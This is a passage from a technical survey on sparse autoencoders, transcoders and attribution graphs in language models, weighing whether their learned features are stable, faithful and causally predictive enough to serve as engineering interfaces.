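To shield a feature or write a contract for it, an engineer has to know which direction the network uses to represent it. Researchers usually estimate these directions in language models with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

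An early detailed demonstration came from Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so they looked for better units than neurons. They approximated each activation vector x as

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

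Here b is a fixed offset, each d_i is a learned direction of length 1, and f_i(x) is the nonnegative strength of that direction in x. Researchers call each direction, together with its strength, a latent, whether or not it matches a feature that the network uses.

The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder computes the values with one linear map and a ReLU:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b) + b_e)$$

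The decoder multiplies each direction by its value and adds up the results. Training adjusts both halves to minimise the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that favours using few latents. Raising λ makes the values sparser and the reconstruction worse. Many newer autoencoders replace the penalty with a top-k step, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.

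Suppose three features share a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart, and the autoencoder has learned exactly those directions. The encoder takes the dot product of the input with each direction. If only the first feature is active, with value 0.8, the dot products are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. The ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero, and the decoder rebuilds the vector exactly. If the second feature is also active, with value 0.6, the dot products become 0.5, 0.2 and −0.7. After the ReLU, only the two active features have nonzero values, but both values are too low, which leaves a squared error of 0.13. A top-k step with k = 1 would miss the second feature. The penalty also causes some underestimation. With λ = 0.1 and only the first feature active, the loss is lowest when the latent's value is 0.75 instead of 0.8.

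Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors. They preferred a simple encoder partly because a stronger method might recover features that the network can't access. They argued that the typical latent was interpretable, but took no position on whether networks are made of features or features are just a convenient description.

### What an interface needs from a dictionary

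To define interfaces, a sparse autoencoder must do more than reconstruct activations. Retraining it from a different random start should produce the same latents, or a contract written for one dictionary won't apply to the next. Each feature should have a single latent, so that anyone checking a part knows which value to check. The reconstruction error should be small, because later layers also take it as input. The latents should also reflect what the network has learned, not only patterns in the text.

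### Agreement between training runs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. They paired the latents of two runs and counted a pair as shared if the directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. For a layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, 42% of about 33,000 latents were shared. For Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, 30% of the autoencoder's 131,000 latents were shared. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of one run's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

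Some of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its similarity to the matched latent in the other run was only 0.10.

Agreement depends heavily on how the dictionaries are designed and trained. It fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents were active at once, and it rose with longer training. Autoencoders with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty agreed more than top-k ones. According to Shi and colleagues, 94% of the latents in one dictionary had a close match in another in an experiment where each had only 3,072 latents, but the experiment used a looser test that compared only decoder directions.

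In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied which latents fail to reappear when an autoencoder is retrained. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a latent had, on average, about a 75% chance of closely matching one in another run. Most latents reappeared either almost always or almost never. Removing the unstable latents, those that rarely reappeared, hurt reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity. Many of the unstable latents responded to surface details such as word fragments.

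The unstable latents also spanned much the same subspace in every run, just as different pairs of axes can span the same plane. A contract could specify the whole subspace as its input, but it would then not distinguish the features inside it. Gerasimov and colleagues also built more stable dictionaries by pooling latents from several runs and keeping those most likely to reappear. After brief retraining, these dictionaries reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones.

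Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should measure consistency routinely, and report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents for top-k autoencoders on language-model activations. Although this is high for a dictionary, it is low for an interface, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to the intended one also picks up 0.6 of whatever lies along some perpendicular direction. The overlaps in the idealised layer of 10,000 features were only 0.03. Similarity varies widely between latents, though, and the most stable ones are well above the average.

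Two training runs can also learn similar directions but activate different latents on the same input. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained top-k autoencoders on Pythia-160M and found an average similarity of 0.81 between matched directions. But only about 40% of the latents active in at least one run on a given input were active in both.

### Splitting and absorption

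A larger dictionary often replaces one latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lower-case l. This splitting is fairly harmless, since an engineer who knows about both latents can add them to the contract.

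Splitting doesn't always reveal finer structure in the network. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on data with exactly two features, each with random variation around it. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. Makelov and colleagues also found that autoencoders in GPT-2 small spread one binary property over at least ten latents, most of which had no clear meaning.

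A latent in a large dictionary can also combine several simpler concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. The second autoencoder explained 55% of the variance in these directions, using about four of its 2,304 latents for each one. A latent for "Einstein" might break down into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Small dictionaries are not definitive either, because adding latents they lacked from a larger dictionary cut the reconstruction error by about 10%.

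Absorption is more serious because it makes a latent fail without warning. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" along one direction and "is the word *short*" along a perpendicular one, each with value 1. Both features are active on the word "short", so a faithful dictionary uses two latents with value 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. An autoencoder can reduce the penalty to 1.41λ by pointing the second latent along the diagonal between the two directions, which reconstructs "short" exactly with a single latent of value 1.41. The first latent's encoder subtracts the "short" value from the "starts with S" value, so the latent is 1 on "sun" and 0 on "short".

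Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model. One latent detected words starting with S quite accurately but did not activate on "short", where a latent for the word itself did. The "short" latent's direction had a similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a supervised classifier, but the latent activated so strongly that it contributed about as much along that direction as the main latent usually did. Setting the "short" latent to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for S when it was asked for the word's first letter. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction. The model therefore still used the information that "short" starts with S, but the dictionary had put that information in the latent for the word itself.

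A contract that takes the main latent as its input would be wrong about "short" by the feature's full value. Checking the inputs that activate the latent most strongly wouldn't reveal the error, because those inputs do start with S.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of autoencoders they tested. Shi and colleagues report that the highest average rates were about 35% of the words whose first letter the classifier identified correctly. The rates rose with larger and sparser dictionaries. The test covers only first letters and depends on several hand-picked thresholds. Chanin and colleagues think it underestimates absorption because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature.

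Absorption can occur without superposition. In a toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues used four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, so the features did not interfere. Absorption still appeared when one feature was active only if another was. Eliminating overlap between a network's features would therefore not make its dictionary reliable.

One remedy is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains nested dictionaries so that the first latents must rebuild the activations without the later ones. In a benchmark that Shi and colleagues discuss, enlarging dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents increased absorption in every design except this one. They caution that imposing a hierarchy in advance doesn't show that the network uses one.

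### What the dictionary leaves out

Larger dictionaries explain more of the activations, with diminishing returns. Shi and colleagues report a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. With n latents, the share of variance left unexplained is roughly

$$0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

This gives 31% for 16,384 latents, 25% for 131,072 and 22% for about a million. The first term suggests that no dictionary of this type would get below 18.6%, but this extrapolates beyond the sizes tested.

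The remainder matters because later layers don't distinguish it from the part that the dictionary explains. If e = x − x̂, a part that reads along direction r receives

$$\langle r, x\rangle = \langle r, b\rangle + \sum_i f_i(x)\langle r, d_i\rangle + \langle r, e\rangle$$

With 22% of the variance unexplained, e is typically about 0.47 times as long as the mean-centered activation vector. The last term could be that large if e pointed along r. It will usually be smaller, but a contract stated only in terms of latents does not bound it.

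Some of the remaining error is structured. Engels and colleagues used a linear map to predict part of the error vector from the activation, and could predict its squared length even better. Passages that were difficult for small dictionaries also tended to be difficult for large ones. Some of this error may come from features that don't fit a single direction, such as the circular arrangement of the days of the week. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Bhalla and colleagues in which dictionaries covered such curved shapes with many overlapping latents.

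Another part of what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct may have no sparse structure. When Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on random Gaussian vectors, enlarging the dictionary barely reduced the error. If real activations contain a similar component, that would explain why their reconstruction error levels off as the dictionary grows.

The remainder might also contain interactions between features. In *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026), an autoencoder with added terms for combinations of latents had 41% lower reconstruction error on OpenLLaMA-3B. But in an earlier version, trained in two stages, linear terms made up 95.5% of the correction, so most of the gain could come from ordinary features that the first dictionary missed.

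### Untrained networks and random directions

Most words and topics are rare, so text is itself sparse, and an autoencoder might find interpretable latents even in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, then trained autoencoders on the activations. A language model described each latent, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted where the latent was active.

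The scores for random and trained networks were often similar, especially for the larger models. As a control, the researchers gave a trained network a new random vector each time a word occurred, which destroyed the structure of the text. The scores then fell to near chance. A good score can therefore reflect the text more than anything the network has learned.

Latents in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific words or word fragments at every depth, while those in the trained network became less tied to specific words in later layers. Heap and colleagues accept that some latents reflect learned computation, but say the usual average scores can't show that they do.

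Other tests do distinguish trained networks from random ones. Shi and colleagues cite a study of transformers trained on chess games, where the correct state of the board is known. The best dictionaries from a trained network scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 for a random network. Supervised classifiers scored 0.98 on the trained network, so even the best dictionaries missed some of what it represented.

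In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network, Gemma-2-2B, but restricted its dictionary. They gave each latent a random initial direction and forced it to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that direction. The restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying a concept with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact in the model's answers without disturbing others.

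These directions could still move substantially. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and reach 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point, whereas two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Autoencoders with fixed directions are a stricter test. They explained only 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for fully trained ones, and were clearly worse at editing facts. But they could match fully trained ones at identifying a concept from one latent. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will fit a given concept by chance.

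Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment on sparse autoencoders. Either way, a high score on these tests isn't enough to justify using a latent as the named input of a contract.

### When recovery is provably unique

Under certain conditions, the data provably determine the dictionary. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true feature directions are the only best solution, apart from their order, in the limit where almost no input has more than one active feature. The proof requires that the dictionary have exactly as many latents as there are features, and that no two feature directions have a positive overlap. The second requirement is severe, because a space of d dimensions can contain at most 2d such directions. A layer with 1,000 dimensions could therefore hold at most 2,000 features.

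*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the smallest set of features behind the data is identifiable even when the number of features is unknown. The result holds if each data point contains only a limited number of features, the features are spread suitably across the data, and there are at least as many data points as features.

The theorem of Nelson and colleagues applies to two autoencoders trained separately on the same kind of data. It says that they will learn nearly the same directions and values, apart from order and sign, under three main conditions:

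- Both rebuild practically every input accurately.
- Directions that are active together, or on any two inputs combined, are close to perpendicular.
- The latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations and with varied values.

The second condition is a weaker form of restricted isometry. Testing full restricted isometry would require checking about 10⁶¹ groups of features in the idealised layer. Nelson and colleagues consider only the groups that occur in the data, which makes their condition possible to estimate. But the guarantee then covers only that data distribution, not inputs that an attacker chooses.

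The first condition is also hard to meet. The theorem's error shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does, but the autoencoders Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had squared reconstruction errors of 0.15 to 0.18 on activation vectors scaled to length 1.

Without a condition on the directions, even a perfectly reproducible dictionary may not determine the latents' values. Suppose a dictionary contains two perpendicular directions and the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. The vector (3, 1) is then the sum of the first pair with values 3 and 1, or of the rotated pair with values of about 2.83 and 1.41. Both sums use two latents and reconstruct the vector exactly. Nelson and colleagues prove more generally that two encoders can use the same dictionary and be equally accurate but activate different latents.

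### Tests with known features

Synthetic data let researchers compare the features an autoencoder learns with the true ones. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and trained four autoencoder designs with 3,200 latents each. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the top-k design recovered 43%. Almost all recovered features were among the most common ones.

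This test is demanding. By the approximate formula for basis pursuit given earlier, exact recovery of the values typically fails above about 14 active features in such a layer, even when the decoder already knows every direction. But reading the values on a single input is a separate problem from learning the directions from many examples. Crowding alone doesn't explain the failure, because success in learning the directions depended on the design. When all the features were equally common, the top-k design found 99.9% of the 3,200 directions, while one of the other designs found only 3.

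A method that reconstructs activations better can even be worse at recovering the true features. In another synthetic benchmark, which Shi and colleagues describe, encoders based on matching pursuit reconstructed activations well but did poorly at finding the true features. They reduced the error by using interference between features. Matching pursuit's low error on Qwen3-4B is therefore weak evidence that its latents were the true features.

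Nelson and colleagues designed an autoencoder to come closer to meeting the conditions of their theorem. They first let latents take negative values, so that one latent can represent two opposite features. They then added a penalty on overlap between directions that are active together, and finally an encoder that refines its values over five rounds. The table shows the share of active latents on which two runs agreed. The synthetic data had 4,096 random features in 768 dimensions.

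| Design | Agreement, synthetic data | Agreement, Pythia-160M | Squared error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 11% | 40% | 0.166 |
| With negative values | 49% | 63% | 0.177 |
| With the overlap penalty as well | 49% | 53% | 0.179 |
| With the five-round encoder as well | 99.7% | 38% | 0.148 |

The full design was almost perfectly stable on synthetic data but the least stable of the four on Pythia, although it had the lowest reconstruction error there. Nelson and colleagues attribute its instability on Pythia to the difficulty of training it. It may also be less stable there because the synthetic vectors are exact sums of a few directions, and real activations may not be. The most stable design on Pythia made only one change, which was to allow negative values, and its runs still disagreed on more than a third of the active latents.

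## Whether dictionary parts predict what the network does

A latent can be stable across training runs and easy to describe without affecting anything the network does. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features by strength, and the strongest require changing a feature and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. A contract needs this kind of evidence too. Anyone who claims that one part of a network passes "Texas" to the next should be able to swap in "California" and predict the output.

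### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how the network computes them from earlier ones. In a transformer, much of that computation happens in the layers of neurons that alternate with the attention heads. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain why these layers are hard to analyse with a sparse autoencoder. Each latent is usually a combination of many neurons, and each neuron applies a nonlinearity, so the effect of an earlier latent on a later one depends on how all those neurons respond to the current input.

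Their alternative is the transcoder, a wide and sparsely active network that imitates a whole layer of neurons. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder but a different target. It receives the layer's input and has to produce the layer's output. With transcoders in place of the neurons, the direct effect of feature s on the reading of a later feature t through the residual stream is

$$a_s \times \langle d_s, e_t\rangle$$

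Here a_s is the value of feature s on the current input, d_s is the direction it writes and e_t is the direction that feature t reads. The weights fix the dot product of d_s and e_t, so only a_s changes with the input. If a_s is 2 and the dot product is 0.3, feature s adds 0.6 to the reading of feature t. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders for language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found the transcoders at least as good as sparse autoencoders in sparsity, accuracy and ease of interpretation.

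Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic extended the idea in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). In their cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of the neurons in that layer and every later one. They trained versions with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest version for the research model had a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5% and an average of 88 active features per token (a word or word fragment). For the largest Haiku version, these figures were 21.7% and 235.

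Letting transcoder features write to many layers makes explanations shorter. In one comparison, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, against 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. But the original model may perform the missing steps. Ameisen and colleagues gave the research model the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", and the single-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, then the two kinds of feature reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer version replaced the chain of Copenhagen features with features in the first layer. The sparsity penalty probably encourages this, because one feature that writes to seven layers tends to incur a smaller penalty than seven features that write to one layer each. If the original model uses the chain, an engineer who relied on the shorter explanation could retrain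 a middle layer without knowing that it took part.

### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model by swapping every layer of neurons for the transcoder's imitation and leaving attention unchanged. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in about 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. Still, a proof about this replacement model would be a poor guide to the original, since their predictions differ on about half of the tested tokens.

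To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a *local* replacement model in three steps:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record how far the transcoder's output is from the neurons' output at every layer and token.
2. They add these differences back as constants, called error terms.
3. They hold the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at the values they had in the original run.

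The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The error terms would produce this match for any transcoder, however bad, so it isn't evidence that the features are right.

With attention and normalisation fixed, every connection between features is linear. The researchers can draw the computation as an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the possible outputs. The connection from feature s to feature t has strength a_s w_{s→t}, where w_{s→t} adds up all the routes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A feature's reading before its threshold applies is the sum of the strengths of its incoming connections.

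A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune it to the nodes that most influence the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained share of behaviour by about 20%. Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so the graph doesn't explain where they come from. In one example graph, before pruning, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens, and the other 39% started at error terms.

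### From Dallas to Austin, and to Sacramento

The best-known attribution graph comes from Anthropic's companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from elsewhere, the model answered "Sacramento".

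This is good evidence that the model computes the state as an intermediate step and that the Texas features represent it. If the model had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state should not have produced the capital of California. The later part of the computation also worked correctly on the new state, much as a subroutine would on a new input.

The swap is weaker evidence of how strongly one feature affects another. When Ameisen and colleagues insert a feature that was absent from a prompt, they often have to give it a value well above its usual range. When they suppress a feature, setting it to zero often changes the output too little, so they have to set it to a negative multiple of its original value. They suspect that their interventions capture the mechanisms only in part. If the Texas features carried all the information about the state that later layers use,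 replacing them with a California feature at its normal strength should be enough.

Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is also automatic. A direct connection in the graph comes from multiplying the direction one feature writes by the direction another reads, so pushing the first feature must move the second almost exactly as the graph predicts, provided that attention stays frozen. For example, suppressing Dallas features is bound to weaken the Texas features they feed directly. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the real test is whether "Austin" then becomes less likely.

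### How well the graphs predict interventions

To test the graphs more systematically, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts in turn and measured how much each later feature changed in the original model. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The rank correlation averaged 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly by size.

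The graph is quite a good guide to which features matter to which, but it is much less useful as a bound on the size of their effects. A rank correlation would stay the same if every real effect were ten times larger than predicted, and this one also left out whether each effect was positive or negative. The researchers kept attention frozen in the original model too, which excluded any effect that a feature has by redirecting attention.

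A second test did measure sizes. The researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared how the activations shifted. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Most of that error comes from the difference in direction, because a similarity of 0.8 would leave about 36% of the squared length of the real shift unexplained even if the predicted shift had the best possible length.

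Over further layers, the direction of the predicted shift got gradually worse, and its size could become wildly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size, since the original model rescales its activations at every layer and the local model can't. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. Lower reconstruction error, the usual aim in training a dictionary, therefore doesn't ensure better predictions of the effects of a change.

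Ameisen and colleagues call the validation in their case studies "very coarse". They mostly changed groups of related features, checked whether the effects went in the expected direction, and chose the layer where the intervention had the greatest effect. A contract would have to predict the size of the effect at a layer specified in advance.

### Why a graph for one prompt is not a contract

A contract holds for every input in a stated set X, whereas an attribution graph is exact for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the graph to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away. They don't say how far from the prompt the error stays below a known limit.

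The error terms are part of the reason. For the prompt about Dallas they are known constants, but another prompt has different ones, and nothing limits their size in advance. They can make up most of the graph on unusual text, such as the disguised requests an attacker would write. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the disguised words was an error term, so they couldn't trace the cause of the refusal.

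Frozen attention is just as limiting. Suppose an attention head puts 90% of its weight on one word and passes on a feature from there. If the next prompt cuts that weight to 30%, the connection is only a third as strong, and nothing in the graph predicts the drop. Sometimes the choice of where to attend is the whole computation. After the sentences "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph for Haiku connects this prediction to the earlier "Sally". The model presumably attended to that name because it also followed "Aunt", but the graph doesn't show this. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer B to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

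The graph also leaves out features that are inactive on the prompt, even when their inactivity affects the response. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which are suppressed by features for familiar people. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan would omit the "can't answer" features unless a researcher thought to add them. If the question used an invented name instead, those features could determine the response.

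Even the list of parts changes from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all of them, because the dictionary had split the concept by context. They usually handle such splits by grouping related features by hand, so an engineer would have to regroup them for each new prompt.

### Side effects and separability

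If features are separate parts, changing one should leave unrelated ones alone. Superposition makes this difficult because a push along one feature's direction also moves the reading of every feature that overlaps with it. In the idealised layer with overlaps of 0.03 or −0.03, a push of strength 1 moves every other reading by 0.03, and a push of strength 17 moves each by 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, the stronger push would make absent features with a positive overlap appear present, and a feature with value 1 and a negative overlap appear absent.

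Steering means pushing a model's activations along a chosen direction to change its behaviour. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, measured its side effects in two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They asked the models to follow ordinary instructions while steering them towards a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. With every method they tried, stronger steering made the models worse at following the instructions.

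Interference would produce this pattern, but so could other causes. A strong push also takes the activations outside their usual range, which could disrupt later layers even if all the features were perpendicular. A model that talks about a bridge may also fail to follow its instructions because the bridge is irrelevant to them. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to measure which other features changed and compare those changes with each feature's overlap with the one that was pushed.

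*Circuit Tracing* tests this more directly with the sum 36 + 59. In Haiku's graph, one path computes the last digit of the answer while others compute its rough size. Ameisen and colleagues set the features for a number ending in 6 to the negative of their original values. The features for an answer of about 92 stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, but the last digit was the one that 9 + 9 would give. When they suppressed the rough-size features instead, the last-digit path was unaffected.

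The two paths are therefore largely separable on this sum, although the effect of a change isn't fully predictable. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

Combining guarantees also requires knowing what happens when two features change at once. Let E(A) be the effect on the output of changing feature A, and E(A, B) the effect of changing both A and B. The interaction is

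$$I(A,B) = E(A,B) - E(A) - E(B)$$

If I is zero, the effects add, and separate tests of A and B are enough to predict the result of changing both. There seem to be few tests of whether effects add. AxBench steers towards one concept at a time. *Circuit Tracing* reports no such test, but one of its examples is suitable. The research model completes the acronym of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, and suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakens the features that prepare the letters DA. The test would compare the effect of suppressing both with the sum of the two separate effects.

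A nonzero interaction wouldn't necessarily indicate interference. For example, a neuron can compute an AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). When both inputs are on, switching off either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, and so does switching off both. The separate effects add up to −2, while the combined effect is −1. The parts that combine "Texas" with "capital" may well behave like this. A useful test would therefore compare the measured interaction with the one the proposed explanation predicts, which isn't always zero.

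Tests that change one feature at a time can also miss interference. Suppose two changes each raise the reading of an absent feature by 0.3, and the detection threshold is 0.5. Neither change causes a false detection alone, but together they raise the reading to 0.6. Checking every pair is feasible for a single token with 88 active features, which has 3,828 pairs. But a dictionary of 10 million features has about 50 trillion pairs, and an attacker could change more than two features at once.

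### Comparisons with simpler methods

If latents match the variables that a model uses, they should be good tools for detecting and controlling its behaviour. AxBench tested both uses in two models, with 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. For detection, a method had to distinguish text that contained a concept from text that did not. The score is the chance that the method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

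For steering, a language model gave each response three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero. A response that mentions the bridge fluently but ignores the instruction therefore scores zero.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
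| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| One direction trained with labels for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen by its existing description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means is a very simple method that subtracts the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat the latents on both tasks. The direction trained with labels was even better at steering, by a large margin, so a limit on what one direction can do can't fully explain the latents' poor score.

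Choosing latents with labelled examples almost closed the gap in detection but didn't help with steering. A latent can therefore be a good sign that a concept is present without being a good way to control it. A contract would need latents that do both, because one part reads the value that another part writes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions of the latents account for at least some of the bad results. An automated system wrote the descriptions, which tended to name particular words instead of broader ideas.

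Better descriptions make a large difference. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled latents in Gemma-2-9B with tags, such as "baseball", that users attached to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They matched each latent with the tag whose posts it activated on most reliably and kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these latents came close to AxBench's LoRA score and matched it for several forums, though prompting remained better.

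Jørgensen and Hansen also used a rough measure of each latent's effect on the output when selecting latents. Leaving that measure out made only a modest difference, so latents chosen purely for when they activated usually had the matching effect as well. This is encouraging for using latents as named parts, and it weakens the general conclusion one might draw from AxBench. But the comparison favours the latents, because Jørgensen and Hansen started from concepts that some latent already matched well. An engineer who needs a contract for a particular safety-critical concept can't choose the concept that way. Jørgensen and Hansen also describe steering as controlled damage to the model, which makes it more useful for research than in a product.

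In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied one such concept, harmful intent. They tried to detect it in requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests wrapped in jailbreaks, which are phrasings meant to get a model to comply. They trained their detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

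A linear probe, a classifier that takes one weighted sum of the activations, was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. No single latent could fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 latents fit them and worked on new examples of the same kind, but it did clearly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Partly because of these results, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

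*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about classifiers across a wider range of datasets. Latents sometimes beat the simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of simpler methods did not consistently improve results.

Researchers disagree about what such tests imply. In an online discussion of the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect dictionary might not help a classifier generalise. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether the dictionary is accurate. Another commenter noted that the labels reflect a human idea of harmful intent, while the model may use a slightly different one. A fairer test would measure whether latents predict the model's own behaviour, such as refusals.

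These objections apply less to another DeepMind result. Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, with no limit on how many latents it could use. This probe, too, did significantly worse on unfamiliar jailbreaks than a probe on the original activations. The reconstruction had therefore lost information about harmful intent, and a contract stated only in terms of latents would omit that information.

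### Dictionaries as a source of hypotheses

Many researchers now defend dictionaries on more modest grounds. One participant in the same discussion compared them to clustering algorithms, which can reveal useful patterns in data without finding its true categories. A researcher can use a dictionary to form a hypothesis and then test it on the original model. If the test is sound, it doesn't matter whether the latent that suggested the hypothesis would reappear in another training run. The Dallas experiment is convincing because the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model, with its activations altered, rather than from a replacement model.

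Dictionaries have also helped researchers find unexpected problems. Smith and colleagues discovered through latents that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. They removed this difference because their probes could have relied on it. They think that with more time they could have found the difference by simpler means. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have since replicated and extended circuit tracing, and they report their results on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring dictionaries.

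Marks sees most of the value of dictionary parts in correcting a model when no labelled data isolates the problem. Marks and colleagues removed a classifier's reliance on gender when processing short biographies by identifying gender-related latents and switching them off, without any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later proved to work well too, which made the task less impressive as a demonstration. Marks maintains that the approach could still help where no such shortcut exists.

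None of these uses requires a complete or exact dictionary, but a guarantee has to account for everything that can affect the output. A dictionary could still help by suggesting the explanation that a proof is based on. A flawed latent would then weaken the bound without making it false, as in the compact proofs for small models.

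## Unwanted connections between features and attempts to remove them

Superposition obscures the connections between features as well as the features themselves. To write a contract, an engineer needs to know which other features each part depends on, so a dictionary would not be enough even if it recovered every feature perfectly.

### Connections forced through too few dimensions

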